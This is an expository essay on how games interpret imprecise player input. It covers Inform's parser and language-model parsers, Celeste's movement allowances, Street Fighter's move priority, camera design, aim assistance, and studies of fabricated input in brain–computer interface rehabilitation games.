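In the Eiffel Tower example, both towers would get 500 + 100 + 60 + 10 + 5 = 675 points, so the parser would ask the player which one they meant. If the author had marked the real tower as scenery, it would get only 665, and the parser would choose the model without asking. If the author had instead given the model a hint of 2 and the real tower a hint of 1, the scores would be 2,675 and 1,675, and the parser would choose the model just as it would with a 10-point lead.

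The numbers are also spaced so that no combination of lower items can outweigh a higher one. For example, all the items below the author's hint add up to at most 676 points, less than one step of the hint. The scores in effect rank readings by the most important item first, using each lower item only to break ties, and don't measure how confident the parser should be.

If the player could tell the tied objects apart in words, the parser asks which one the player means, inserts the reply into the original command, and parses it again. If the player types GET COIN and then answers "gold", the parser processes GET GOLD COIN. This works only if the question shows the player which words to use. Inform 7's *Clarification and Correction* describes a game in which some apples have bites taken out of them. The parser can distinguish a bitten apple from a whole one, but neither object's name mentions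 the difference, so it asks, "Which do you mean, an apple or the apple?" The author has to add "bitten" and "pristine" to the names before the player can answer.

### Guessing the verb

Players call it "guess the verb" when they know exactly what to do but can't find the words for it. Graham Nelson, who created Inform, set out a seventeen-point bill of rights for players in *The Craft of the Adventure* (1995). It includes the rights not to have to type exactly the right verb, to use reasonable synonyms, and to have a decent parser. Nelson also includes the rule that an irrevocable act is fair only if the player has had due warning.

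Nelson's main example is from the game *Sorcerer*. When a player types UNLOCK JOURNAL, the game displays a message that it is using the small key, then one that no spell would help. OPEN JOURNAL opens the journal with the same key. Nelson considers this misleading enough to count as a bug. In Inform's *The design of puzzles*, he calls the problem the "What's-the-Verb" syndrome and adds an example from *Ballyhoo*, where only one of "whip lion" and "hit lion with whip" tames the lion.

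A game can be too tolerant in the verbs it accepts. If it treats "push", "pull" and "rotate" as the same action, the player can no longer choose between them. The verb USE saves players from searching for the right word, but it may also encourage them to think that each object has only one purpose.

The Inform Recipe Book, a companion to the manual, advises game authors to let the parser guess only when the guess is sure to be reliable. Inform's *Designing New Commands* uses the example of a command for firing a gun. SHOOT HENRY leaves out the weapon, but if the game has only one gun, the parser should assume that the player means that one. Authors can be sure of this guess because they put every gun in the game. SHOOT PISTOL leaves out the target, which could be anything, so the parser should ask what to shoot at.

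Players can also give more information than a command needs. Suppose a game's BURN command works the same way whatever starts the fire. Ignoring the last two words of BURN BOX WITH MATCH would be harmless, but ignoring them in BURN BOX WITH ACID would set fire to the box, which is not what the player asked for. The Recipe Book suggests explaining that BURN needs only an object. In another of its examples, the game ignores the end of ATTACK TROLL WITH SWORD, but first tells the player which words it is ignoring.

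### Emily Short's argument against the open prompt

In *So, Do We Need This Parser Thing Anyway?* (Short, 2010), the interactive fiction author Emily Short writes that "the command prompt is a lie", because it suggests that people can type anything and the program will understand. She argues that this is the main problem and that better guessing would not solve it. Newcomers' first few moves, or even their first few dozen, may all fail, and she says they often react with "enraged frustration".

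She did not think looser parsing would necessarily make better games. Adrift, a system that partly relies on keywords, often misinterpreted commands in comical ways because it missed important parts of a sentence. More ambitious language processing had also disappointed players, because it either failed to do what they wanted or made it hard to tell what effect their words had. Her examples were *Façade*, a drama in which the player types freely to a quarrelling couple, and *Starship Titanic*, in which the player holds typed conversations with robots.

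*Real-Time World Crafting* (Drake and Dong, 2025) explains that *Façade* matched whatever the player typed to the closest response its writers had prepared. This avoided many error messages, but the couple in the game could react to a remark that the program had not understood. Short also pointed out that a better parser makes more work for the author. If it accepts OPEN DOOR QUIETLY, for example, the game needs some way to represent noise and who can hear it.

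Short wanted games to show players what they could do. She thought the average beginner would be happier with a smaller vocabulary that the game listed in full. Some games already highlighted important nouns in the text, and she sketched a system in which the player picks a noun and sees a list of verbs that work with it. Authors would no longer have to write replies to pointless commands such as TOUCH MOON.

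Short acknowledged that a full list would be hideous, since a typical game has dozens of verbs and hundreds of nouns, and that players would lose the pleasure of discovering an unlisted command such as TWIRL MUSTACHE. One reader worried that listing BURN DOOR would give away the solution to a puzzle. Another compared the parser to an operating system's command line, which limits the audience but gives experts a lot of power. Short replied that most people use command lines only because they have to.

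She based her argument on experience and on reactions she had read, not on a trial, and said she didn't know how well the optional tutorials in her own games had worked. But a later game gives her view some support. In 2023 Square Enix released a new version of *The Portopia Serial Murder Case*, a detective game from 1983, with language processing that was supposed to end the search for the right wording. The reviewer for PC Gamer's *Square Enix's free 'AI tech preview'* tried four ways of questioning a bartender about the murder before "ask about Kozo", which named the victim, worked. Three requests to show the bartender a photograph also failed. The reviewer then opened a display of sentences that the program rated as similar to the input, and found the one it would accept.

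### Language models as parsers

Today's language models can understand far more than the software in *Portopia*. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why can't the parser just be an LLM?* distinguishes two ways of using them. A model can match an unrecognised command to one the game already accepts, or it can invent a response that changes the game's world.

The first approach can make games much easier to start playing. The developer of a game with a language-model parser reports in *Using generative AI for sub-tasks in text adventures?* that when a high school computer science class tried both kinds of game, no student kept playing the older Inform ones. The developer had an interest in the result, and the games differed in other ways, but Short worried about this kind of reaction from beginners. In *Talking-to-Build* (2025), a study of 30 people who played *Minecraft* with different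 interfaces, typed commands came across as "restricted and boring", while participants praised the language-model version as more expressive.

However, rewriting a command can lose part of it. *Glulxe with LLM-based User Input Parsing* used a language model to rewrite players' commands for existing Inform games, without changing the games. In one test, the model turned "take the diamond and the watch" into TAKE DIAMOND. The developer had told it to choose a single object, wrongly believing that most games could not handle two. The developer later removed that instruction. Players could bypass the model by putting their input in brackets.

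A tester in *Please beta test this new parser* kept trying to put on clean clothing in another game, but the model changed the command to WEAR CLOTHES. The game could not resolve this, so the tester got stuck in a loop. The model had removed "clean", the one word that might have identified which clothes the tester meant. Without the model, a player might have had to try several phrasings, but the game would at least have received that word.

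A traditional parser usually rejects input it can't interpret. A model can nearly always produce some valid command, so a misunderstanding is more likely to end in a wrong action. DreadXP's page for *I Doesn't Exist*, a text adventure with freer language input, promised freedom from predetermined commands. One player complained in *What is a "parser" game?* that the game often changed input into something wildly different without giving a reason. The player wanted any such parser to show how it had interpreted the input and explain why it failed. A reviewer for Adventure Game Hotspot thought the same parser handled conversational English well. Both could be right, since a parser can handle most sentences well and still not help the player when it fails on the rest.

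Letting the model decide what happens also lets players argue with it. In an example from *PAYADOR* (2025), a system twice told a player that they had no bazooka, then accepted it as a weapon when the player insisted. To prevent this, a game can keep facts such as the player's possessions in ordinary code. It can also treat what the player types as an attempt and decide separately whether it succeeds, so that players can't make something happen just by saying it did. If someone types "the guard falls asleep", the game interprets this as trying to get the guard to sleep, then applies its rules or rolls a die. A game also has to recognise when a remark is not a command. A contributor to *Does anyone use AI game masters for solo storytelling?* notes that saying one could murder Bob sometimes is very different from typing KILL BOB.

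Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, tested a design in which the model could only choose from changes the programmers had prepared. It could move an object, open up a blocked location or move the player's character, and ordinary code then checked and carried out the change. Eight people played two short scenarios, and all finished both. One player got into a garden through a window mentioned in the kitchen's description, bypassing the locked door the designers had intended as the obstacle.

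Some of the errors in this study were failures of understanding. For example, the model accepted wrong answers to a riddle from two players, even though it had been given the right answer. The study used Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes like this. But a better model would not have fixed all the errors. When one player tried to pick up "the other hammer", the system could not tell which of two hammers this was, because it kept no record of the conversation. When players typed that they would go to the kitchen and put down a pet turtle, the game could not carry out the steps in that order, even if the model understood the sentence, because the program always moved objects before it moved the player.

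Drake and Dong found a similar gap between valid commands and intended results in a game where players describe magic spells. The models translated almost every description into a script the game could run, and anything unusable became a harmless "fizzle". In a second experiment, a model had to reconstruct existing spells from descriptions, and it came much closer with technical descriptions than with narrative ones. This suggests that players would still benefit from knowing which components the game builds spells from.

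Natural language doesn't make a complicated task simple, either. In *IF:CARGO*, a puzzle game tested by Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), players control robots by writing IF and THEN rules in their own words, which a model translates into a fixed set of commands. The 24 players needed an average of 1.04 attempts on the first level with several robots and rated its controllability at 4.67 out of 5. On the next level, they needed 4.04 attempts and rated it 3.42. Players could write freely on both levels, but coordinating the robots had become harder. The study did not compare free text with an ordinary rule editor, so it can't show whether free text helped. Hsu and colleagues suggest showing players a preview of the translated rule. This would work like Inform's bracketed line, except that players would see it in time to make changes.

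Short complained that parsers reject reasonable wording, a problem that language models have largely fixed. Her preference for a small vocabulary also looks less convincing now that many players have found free text more enjoyable, although some players in *IF:CARGO* thought that removing free text would give them less to think about. But she is still right that an empty text box doesn't show players what the game can do. When a model understands every sentence, players may not notice the game's limits until an action goes wrong.

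The challenge in *AI Says*, a game announced in October 2026, comes from a related problem. The player guides a character past spikes and hydraulic hammers by giving spoken or written instructions to an AI that cannot see the hazards. Bannier (2026) explains in *'AI Says' choose your words carefully* that the character will follow "walk forward" exactly, but may walk off a platform if the player doesn't specify where to stop. The instruction has only one reading, and the AI understands it correctly, but it can't see the edge that is visible to the player.

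## How action games accept imprecise button presses

Inform's parser can stop to ask which tower a player means. An action game has to respond almost at once, because a falling character would land before the player had read the question. These games typically redraw the screen 60 times a second, and each redraw is called a frame. Suppose a player presses jump two frames after running off a ledge. Taken literally, the press does nothing, because a character in mid-air has nothing to jump from. Many games make the character jump anyway. This is an example of input forgiveness, which means treating a press that is slightly early, late or out of place as the one the player probably meant to make.

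### Small allowances in Celeste

*Celeste* (2018) is a difficult platform game in which a woman called Madeline climbs a mountain by running, jumping, clinging to walls and dashing through the air. In March 2020 Maddy Thorson, who developed it with Noel Berry and others, posted a list of ten ways the game bends its rules in the player's favour. Maddy Makes Games' *Celeste & Forgiveness* reproduces the list and notes that the team probably didn't invent any of these techniques.

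Coyote time, named after the cartoon coyote who hangs in the air before falling, lets Madeline jump for a short time after leaving a ledge. The window lasts five frames, or about 0.08 seconds, according to the fan-written Celeste Wiki. Jump buffering handles presses that come too early. If the player presses jump just before Madeline lands and keeps holding the button, she jumps on the exact frame she touches the ground. The player can cancel the jump by letting go before she lands.

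Other allowances concern position. If Madeline bumps her head on a corner, the game moves her sideways, by up to five pixels according to the wiki, so that she can keep moving upwards. If she clips a corner while dashing sideways, the game lifts her onto the ledge. She can also do an ordinary wall jump from two pixels away, which is a quarter of the width of a level tile. The game gives more leeway for a super wall jump, a harder move that the player performs while dashing upwards. Thorson thinks she can be five pixels from the wall for that jump.

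These guesses are safe because the press has hardly any other plausible meaning. A player who presses jump just after leaving a ledge was almost certainly trying to jump off it. The press would otherwise have done nothing, so treating it as a jump doesn't override another command.

Wiltshire's *Why Celeste's dash feels great* quotes Berry as saying that much of the code was based on "what we think the player wants to do". The developers wanted the difficulty to come from the levels, not from missing a jump by a pixel. The game doesn't announce its corrections, and players may not notice them. Blizzard Watch's *Developers have been subtly cheating to help us win* (2020) describes its writer's long-held feeling that the game was on the player's side, which Thorson's list confirmed.

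### Turning one jump into another

The last item on Thorson's list deals with a button press that could plausibly mean two things. When Madeline clings to a wall, she can jump straight up, which uses a lot of her limited stamina, or away from the wall, which uses none and pushes her strongly outwards. The player presses jump for both, but to jump away also pushes the stick away from the wall. If the stick moves slightly after the button press, the game first receives exactly the input for a jump straight up.

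A player might press jump and then, three frames later, press away from the wall. The first press alone doesn't show which jump the player wants. Waiting a few frames for a direction would delay every jump from a wall. But if the game treated the first press as final, Madeline would lose stamina and keep rising beside the wall when the player wanted to leave it.

*Celeste* starts the upward jump immediately and deducts the stamina. If the player presses away from the wall within a short grace period, the game returns the stamina and applies the sideways push it would have applied if they had pressed away at the start. The game can therefore use the later press as evidence of which jump the player wanted without delaying its response.

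This works partly because a few frames of the wrong jump leave little to undo. The game only has to add a sideways push to the upward movement and restore the stamina that the jump used. Converting the jump would be much harder if Madeline had already hit a spike.

The grace period also has to be long enough to include players who are a little slow with the stick, but short enough to exclude those who wanted to jump up, saw something above them and decided to move away. People need roughly a fifth of a second to react to what they see, so a press that comes only a few frames after the first is almost certainly part of the original plan, while one that comes half a second later may well reflect a new plan.

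### Fireballs and dragon punches

Fighting games have many more moves than buttons, so the player performs a special move by moving the stick through a sequence of directions and pressing a button. In the *Street Fighter* series, the character Ryu throws a fireball when the player enters down, down-forward (diagonal) and forward (towards the opponent), then presses punch. For a dragon punch, a rising uppercut that works well against a jumping opponent, the sequence is forward, down, down-forward and punch.

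*Misconceptions of the SF4 Game System Mechanics*, a player's guide to *Street Fighter IV*, explains why people who walk forward and immediately try to throw a fireball get a dragon punch instead. Players hold the stick forward to walk, so the game receives a forward input that they didn't intend as part of the fireball command.

| Input | Progress of the dragon punch | Progress of the fireball |
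|---|---|---|
| Forward, to walk | 1 of 3 directions | None |
| Down | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Down-forward | Complete | 2 of 3 |
| Forward, with punch | Still valid | Complete |

Strictly, the player should press punch at down-forward to do a dragon punch, but here the player presses it one direction later. The game stores recent inputs for a few frames so that players don't have to time the button press exactly. When the player presses punch, the game therefore counts both sequences as complete.

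The game settles the conflict with a fixed ranking of moves, called move priority. The ranking varies slightly between characters, but the guide gives a general one. Among attacks that need a stick movement, it lists the powerful super and ultra moves first, followed by full circles, half circles, dragon punches and quarter circles such as the fireball. Ordinary punches and kicks come last. The dragon punch ranks above the fireball, so Ryu performs an uppercut.

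The game has to rank moves somehow, because every fireball includes a press of the punch button, and if ordinary punches came first, nobody could throw a fireball. It is harder to decide whether the dragon punch or the fireball should come first. A player who wants a dragon punch but pushes the stick slightly too far at the end also enters forward, down, down-forward and forward. If the fireball had priority, this player would throw one underneath an opponent who was already in the air. No fixed ranking can satisfy both this player and one who enters the same directions wanting a fireball. A program might do better by checking how long the player held the first forward, since a long hold suggests the player was walking.

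The guide advises players to pause before entering the fireball, with the stick anywhere except forward or down-forward, until the first forward input no longer counts. Players therefore have to learn how the game guesses and adapt their input to it.

*Street Fighter IV* also treats releasing a button as pressing it for special moves, which causes similar trouble. A player who moves the stick too much while entering a dragon punch and then lets go of the button can trigger a super move by accident. Holding the button down prevents this.

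*Street Fighter III: 3rd Strike* let players perform a super move by pressing punch one direction before the end of its sequence. When they did the same in *Street Fighter IV*, they got a stronger version of the dragon punch instead, because the directions they had entered ended in forward, down and down-forward, the sequence for a dragon punch. Many of them blamed the new game's shortcuts, but the guide says they were pressing punch too early.

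### How looser inputs led to combos

The first *Street Fighter* was so strict about inputs that its special moves were almost impossible to perform. According to *Stop Bugging Me* (Infil and blackadde, 2017), its publisher, Capcom, set out to loosen the input requirements in *Street Fighter II* (1991). A player who pressed the button slightly too soon would normally have got an ordinary punch instead of a special move, so the sequel allowed a grace period in which a special move could replace a punch or kick that had just begun. Like the stamina refund in *Celeste*, this changed one move into another after it had started.

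Capcom's *SF Seminar* explains that some punches and kicks were so quick that they could hit the opponent before the grace period ended. The special move then replaced the rest of the first attack, including the fighter's recovery time, so the second attack could follow immediately. Akira Nishitani, the lead designer, confirmed on Twitter that the team discovered this side effect only after making special moves easier, as Game Developer reported. Such sequences, known as combos, became a staple of fighting games.

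Later games had the same kind of rule, and players found other uses for it. In *3rd Strike*, if a player presses an attack button and then enters a throw two or three frames later, the game treats the attack as a mistake and performs the throw instead. But some attacks begin by moving the character forward, and canceling them doesn't move the character back. Infil and blackadde explain that players start these attacks on purpose to throw opponents who would otherwise be out of reach.

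*Capcom vs. SNK 2* had a more disruptive version. A player could replace a roll with a special move during the roll's first three frames, and the special move kept the roll's temporary invincibility. Players who didn't know the trick were at a severe disadvantage against those who did, and Infil and blackadde write that the game came to revolve around it. These games replaced the first move without removing all its effects, whereas *Celeste* restores the stamina used by the first jump when it changes that jump into another.

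Players can also make an input ambiguous on purpose. In *Street Fighter V*, a player getting up from the floor had to guess whether the opponent would attack or try a throw. Some players found that they could block briefly, then jump backwards while entering the command to escape a throw. Depending on what the opponent did, the character would block the attack, escape the throw or jump away, so the player no longer had to guess. Capcom removed the trick in an update.

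### Sirlin's fixed timing window

David Sirlin oversaw the gameplay of *Super Street Fighter II Turbo HD Remix*, a remake of an arcade game. In the original, a player entering a dragon punch had between 8 and 15 frames to get from one direction to the next. The game chose the limit at random and seldom allowed the full 15. In *Street Fighter HD Remix Design Overview*, Sirlin says the remake always allows 15 frames, a quarter of a second.

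Under the old rule, a player who took 12 frames would succeed on some attempts and fail on others with the same movement, and could not tell from one failure whether the movement was wrong or the limit had been unusually short. The new rule is more generous and more predictable, and Sirlin reports no test of which change helped more. The longer window probably also makes accidental dragon punches more likely, since a forward press from walking remains valid for longer, but players can learn how long to pause to avoid them.

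Sirlin removed some other errors by changing the commands themselves. The wrestler Zangief's best-known throw had required a full circle of the stick. The circle passes through up, which also makes a character jump, so players often jumped by accident. The remake accepts a half circle followed by a press in the opposite direction, which avoids up. It still accepts the full circle, so nobody had to relearn the throw.

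Some players objected that easier commands would dumb the game down or leave too little to separate good players from bad ones. Sirlin, who had competed in *Street Fighter* tournaments for 16 years, replied that experts could already perform the moves and would hardly be affected, while beginners would reach the interesting part, outwitting an opponent, without hundreds of hours of practice. He gives no figures on whether beginners did. His argument is convincing for moves that experts perform reliably, but less so for tricks like the roll in *Capcom vs. SNK 2*. Even very good players sometimes got that wrong, and *Stop Bugging Me* describes one co-writer's enjoyment of watching people do it with ease.

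### Cameras that give way to the player

In a game with a movable camera, the software may also have to guess where the player wants to look. John Nesky, who designed the camera for *Journey* (2012), gave a talk in 2014 on camera mistakes that he and others had made. According to *50 common game camera mistakes* (2016), a set of notes on the talk, he compared steering a character and a camera at the same time to patting one's head while rubbing one's belly. He recommended that the software control much of the camera's movement. The camera should drift round behind a moving character, because people usually want to see where they are going. At important places, designers can add hidden hints that turn the camera towards something worth seeing.

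The camera also has to avoid obstacles, and sometimes the player turns it towards one. *50 common game camera mistakes* gives Nesky's rule as "when avoidance and intent conflict, intent wins". The game should let the view turn towards a wall and bring the camera closer to the character so that it fits, instead of pushing the view away.

The software then needs a rule for when it may start steering the camera again. Nesky reasons that a player who has deliberately turned to look at something probably wants to examine it, so if nothing important is happening, the camera should rest for a moment or until the character moves. Movement seems to be better evidence than elapsed time that the player has finished looking, because some people look at a view for much longer than others. It isn't conclusive, though, since a player can look sideways while walking. Nesky also allows for cases where the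 game has to take control away completely, and advises designers to make sure the camera is already showing what the player needs to see.

VICE's *Lights, Camera, Distraction* contrasts *Journey* with *Super Mario 64*, whose camera returns to its starting position if the player moves it somewhere the game doesn't allow. Players lining up a jump could lose the angle they had just chosen. In the same piece, Jonas Kaerlev, senior designer of *A Hat in Time*, argues that players should get the angle they want even if the game rates it as terrible.

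Daedalic Entertainment based a camera on Nesky's talk, and Unreal Engine's *Six ingredients for a dynamic third person camera* describes how each player input turns off the automatic steering for a cooldown period. By contrast, 80 Level's *Third-Person Camera Movement Trick In The Legend Of Zelda* reports that some automatic movement in *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* depends on player input. After a wall has forced the camera close to the character and is no longer in the way, the camera moves back gradually, and only in response to input.

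A game that responds to every input will also respond to accidental ones. In *Journey*, players can turn the camera by tilting the controller, but they may also tilt it by accident when they shift on the sofa. Unlike a stick, a handheld controller has no natural centre to return to. Nesky's solution, according to *50 common game camera mistakes*, is to keep adjusting the neutral position to the player's posture.

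### Conditions for guessing without asking

Developers and players wrote most of these accounts, and none compares a forgiving version of a game with a strict one in a controlled trial. The examples still suggest when guesses about what a player meant are likely to work.

A game can guess more accurately when the player has few possible goals. In *Celeste*, Madeline can dash in eight directions, and Wiltshire reports that players complain most often about dashing in the wrong one. Yet the game corrects the stick only slightly. Its levels call for dashes in every direction, so when the stick is halfway between up and up-right, there is little basis for choosing either. The developers did make the two downward diagonals slightly easier to hit, because players rarely need to dash straight down. Berry said that reading the stick over several frames might help, but that averaging the readings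 could produce the wrong direction when a player flicked the stick quickly.

The designer also has to know what those goals are. Thorson and Berry had an advantage because they built both the levels and the controls. They watched friends play and get stuck in the same place over and over. The friends probably wouldn't have recognised that anything was wrong with the game, but the developers could see what they were trying to do and adjust the level or the controls.

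Even so, the developers didn't foresee everything players would want. Speedrunners, who try to finish the game as fast as possible, use coyote time to get more distance from a jump and the sideways nudge at corners to get past spikes. Thorson, who programmed the movement system, told VICE that many of them understand it better than Thorson does. In one technique, the player dashes down and releases the down key within four frames, which makes Madeline dash sideways while crouching and fit through smaller gaps. According to the wiki, a later version of *Celeste* added a separate control for crouching dashes, so players no longer needed the awkward key sequence.

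Feedback is immediate in all these games. Madeline moves as soon as the player presses a button, so the player can see what the game did and often correct it by steering. The player can also move a badly placed camera at any time. If a wrong guess kills Madeline, she restarts in the same room, usually only a few seconds back. A wrong guess is more serious in *Street Fighter*. An unwanted dragon punch that misses leaves Ryu unable to defend himself as he comes down, so the opponent can land a hit that may decide a close tournament match.

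## How players react when a game helps them aim or acts for them

Researchers have tested two kinds of help related to the small allowances in *Celeste*. In some experiments, a shooting game improved the player's aim. In others, players used an unreliable device, such as a headset that reads brain signals, and the game sometimes acted for them. These players rated their frustration and their perceived control, meaning how much they felt they caused what happened.

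### Help with aiming

In a shooting game, the player moves a crosshair over a target and fires. This is hard to do quickly with a thumbstick, so many games offer aim assistance. *Aim Assistance in Video Games* (Kostic, Kisic and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier researchers to define it as "algorithmic changes that alter the accuracy of targeting movements". Common techniques include the following.

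- Target gravity pulls the crosshair towards a nearby target.
- Sticky targets slow the crosshair when it is on or near a target, so the player is less likely to overshoot.
- An area cursor replaces the crosshair's single point with a larger region, and a shot hits if the target is anywhere inside it.
- Bullet magnetism leaves the crosshair alone and bends the path of the shot towards a target close to it.

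All four assume that the player wants to hit whatever is nearest to the crosshair. If two opponents stand side by side, the game may help the player hit the wrong one.

*Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* (Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues, 2011) used the first three techniques to make matches between strong and weak players closer. In a two-dimensional shooting gallery, area cursors and target gravity significantly narrowed the gap in scores. Weaker players had more fun when the help made them competitive, and they still thought the help was good for group play after learning about it.

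Helping players aim proved harder in three-dimensional games than in two-dimensional ones. *The Effectiveness (or Lack Thereof) of Aim-Assist Techniques in First-Person Shooter Games* (Vicencio-Moreira, Mandryk and colleagues, 2014) tested five techniques in a game that shows the world through the character's eyes. The techniques worked well on a target range but less well once the researchers added elements of a real game. Bullet magnetism and area cursors worked in the widest range of situations. Some of the other techniques were too noticeable, and some that had worked in two dimensions failed in anything resembling a real game. One likely reason is that the crosshair in first-person games stays in the centre of the screen, so pulling it towards a target turns the player's whole view, whereas bullet magnetism and area cursors change only what the shot hits.

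According to A11y Paradise's *Aim Assist*, better aim may not be enough to beat a skilled opponent, who also knows the map and has a better sense of where everyone is. Vicencio-Moreira's master's thesis, *Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games* (2016), reports five studies of stronger ways to balance a match. These methods worked even when players differed greatly in skill, and players of all levels enjoyed the game more.

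Mandryk's group found no negative effects when people playing a mock-up multiplayer game knew that some players had aim assistance, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Aim assist in the crosshairs*. But volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake. A11y Paradise notes that stigma and the fear of being called a cheat can affect whether people use aim assistance.

### How much control players need

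A brain–computer interface records electrical activity from the scalp, and a program tries to detect, for example, when the user imagines closing a hand. Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark study games that use these devices to help stroke patients recover movement. Patients have to imagine the same movement many times, and the device often fails to detect it. The failures frustrate them, which can make them give up and makes their brain signals harder to read.

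With real brain signals, researchers can't be sure what the user was trying to do at a given moment, so many use a reliable device and make it fail on purpose. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, van de Laar and colleagues had 158 people guide a hamster through a maze with a keyboard. The program sometimes moved the hamster in the wrong direction or ignored the key, and the researchers varied how often this happened. The more often the hamster moved as directed, the more in control and less frustrated players felt. Fun peaked at about 96% control, slightly short of perfect.

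*Who willed it?* (Hougaard, Rossau and colleagues, 2021) compares the maze with an experiment by Évain and colleagues in which people tried to select one of three flickering squares by looking at it. Frustration began to rise when control fell below 91% in the maze, but only below 83% with the squares. Hougaard's group thinks the consequences of an error explain most of the difference. After selecting the wrong square, participants moved on to the next attempt, whereas a wrong turn in the maze could take the hamster further from the exit. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their input devices, the length of the sessions and how quickly people saw the result.

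### Successes that the player did not cause

Hougaard and colleagues then tested what they call fabricated input. When the device fails to detect the player's attempt, the program sometimes generates a success and displays it exactly like a real one.

Participants wore a headband that they believed detected their blinks from brain activity, but a hidden eye tracker on the laptop actually detected them. In the first study, 20 students blinked to make a kiwi jump over obstacles. Each session had 20 obstacles, with five seconds to blink at each, and the game responded to the player's blinks at only ten of them. It added no fabricated successes in one session, three in another and six in a third. On a scale from 0 to 1, average perceived control rose from 0.40 with no fabricated successes to 0.59 with six, while frustration fell from 0.65 to 0.47.

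In the second study, 26 university employees blinked to squeeze a ball on the screen. This study added two sessions, one with ten fabricated successes and one in which every blink worked.

| Real successes (of 20) | Fabricated successes | Perceived control | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

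The ball was meant to squeeze on all 20 attempts in each of the last two sessions, but participants felt much less in control when half the successes were fabricated. Fabricated successes came at random moments, often after several blinks had failed. The share of blinks that got a response explained 60% of the variation in perceived control, while the share of attempts that ended in success explained 48%.

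Most people did not work out that the researchers were manipulating the game's responses, though nine of the 20 students in the first study suspected it in some way. In the second study, some participants thought the system was slow or that they had to blink differently for each colour of ball. People could also underestimate their control. In the session without fabricated input, one participant saw "no correlation between blink and squeeze", although blinks had caused every squeeze.

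*Modulating Frustration and Agency Using Fabricated Input for Motor Imagery BCIs* (Hougaard, Knoche and colleagues, 2022) is a follow-up that used the same two games. Sixteen healthy people played with a real brain–computer interface, and 13 stroke patients played by blinking. Again, players felt more in control and less frustrated when they saw more successes. For the healthy players, the share of attempts that succeeded explained 55% of the variation in perceived control, while the rate at which the device detected imagined movements explained 28%. The patients reacted less strongly. Their perceived control rose from 0.54 without fabricated input to 0.87 when it filled in for all the failures in the kiwi game, and from 0.59 to 0.78 in the ball game. They felt more in control to begin with than the healthy participants in the 2021 study, perhaps because they expected less of the technology,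 but the researchers had not tested this.

### A helper who takes the fishing rod

*Implementing Performance Accommodation Mechanisms in Online BCI for Stroke Rehabilitation* (Jochumsen, Hougaard and colleagues, 2022) tested help that players could see, unlike fabricated input, which is hidden. Nineteen healthy people played a fishing game with a real brain–computer interface. Once a fish was on the hook, the player had two seconds to imagine closing their right hand. Each success reeled the fish closer, each failure let it pull away, and after three failures it escaped.

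Everyone first played 20 attempts without help, then 20 with each of three kinds of help, in varying order.

- In augmented success, the fisherman sometimes became stronger, so that a successful attempt reeled the fish in twice as far.
- In mitigated failure, a clamp sometimes held the line, so that the fish stayed where it was.
- In input override, a girl sometimes ran in, took the rod and reeled in the fish herself.

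With input override, the game overrules the player, not the other way round.

The researchers conclude that input override frustrated the players most. The averages below come from each player's published ratings, which again run from 0 to 1. They cover 18 players, or 17 for mitigated failure, because some data were missing.

| Session | Attempts that reeled in the fish | Fish lost | Perceived control | Frustration |
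|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 57% | 1.6 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Augmented success | 42% | 2.6 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Mitigated failure | 40% | 1.4 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Input override | 67% | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Frustration was indeed highest with input override, but only about half a point higher than with no help on the original seven-point scale. The paper's statistical models do not confirm the difference. The number of fish lost predicted frustration best, and models that included the kind or amount of help predicted it no better than a model that left help out. The claim rests mainly on the interviews, in which 13 of the 19 players said the girl's interventions frustrated them. Several said they hadn't wanted her help, and two said catching a fish was less rewarding because of it.

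The interviews and the ratings don't necessarily conflict. Players rated each session as a whole, and they lost the fewest fish when the girl helped. Some may have been annoyed with her but pleased with the catch, and a single rating would combine both reactions.

With help, perceived control fell among players who used the device well and rose among those who used it poorly. For the six players who succeeded in at least 75% of their unaided attempts, it averaged 0.92 without help and 0.53 with input override, even though slightly more of their attempts ended well with the override. For the five who succeeded in 35% or fewer, it rose from 0.20 to 0.37. Part of this pattern may be chance, because players who do unusually well or badly in one session tend to be closer to average in the next.

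The design of the experiment also put good users at a disadvantage. To give everyone enough help, the game chose in advance the attempts in which the girl or the clamp would appear, regardless of what the player did. In about half of her interventions, the girl took over from a player who had just succeeded. The clamp turned 13% of all attempts from successes into nothing, and in the augmented-success session the game turned 12% from successes into failures to keep players from doing too well. The researchers say that in normal use the girl and the clamp would appear only after a failure. Good users might object much less to a helper who didn't interrupt them while they were succeeding.

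The unaided session always came first, so any difference between it and the later sessions may be due to practice or fatigue rather than the help. Comparisons among the three kinds of help are more reliable because their order varied.

### Stroke patients and students

Hougaard, Knoche and colleagues (2025), in *Experience of Virtual Help in a Simulated BCI Stroke Rehabilitation Serious Game*, gave the fishing game to 19 stroke patients with an average age of 61. The patients played by blinking, with an eye tracker again hidden behind a fake headband, and the game capped their success at 70% of attempts. Three patients' blinks did not register, leaving 16 sets of ratings.

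These patients rated their perceived control highest with input override, at an average of 5.69 out of 7, compared with 5.31 without help, although the difference was not statistically significant. They rated it lowest with augmented success, at 3.75. Frustration was low throughout, between 2.12 and 2.88, and did not depend significantly on the kind of help. One patient explained that losing fish in a game did not annoy him.

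The help had changed since the 2022 study, so this result may not be the reversal it appears to be. The helper, now a woman, stepped in only after a failed attempt. With her help, 87% of attempts ended well, compared with 60% without it. In 2022, help had raised the success rate by only ten percentage points. The number of times the fish moved closer predicted the patients' perceived control better than the kind of help did. This fits the 2021 finding that people feel more in control when they see more successes, even if they did not cause all of them.

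Augmented success did badly mostly because of a design mistake. The game activated it only when there was room to reel the fish in twice as far, and when there wasn't room, it ignored more of the player's blinks. Only 30% of attempts succeeded, and patients lost about four fish per session instead of one or two. Their low ratings therefore don't show that they disliked having their own successes amplified.

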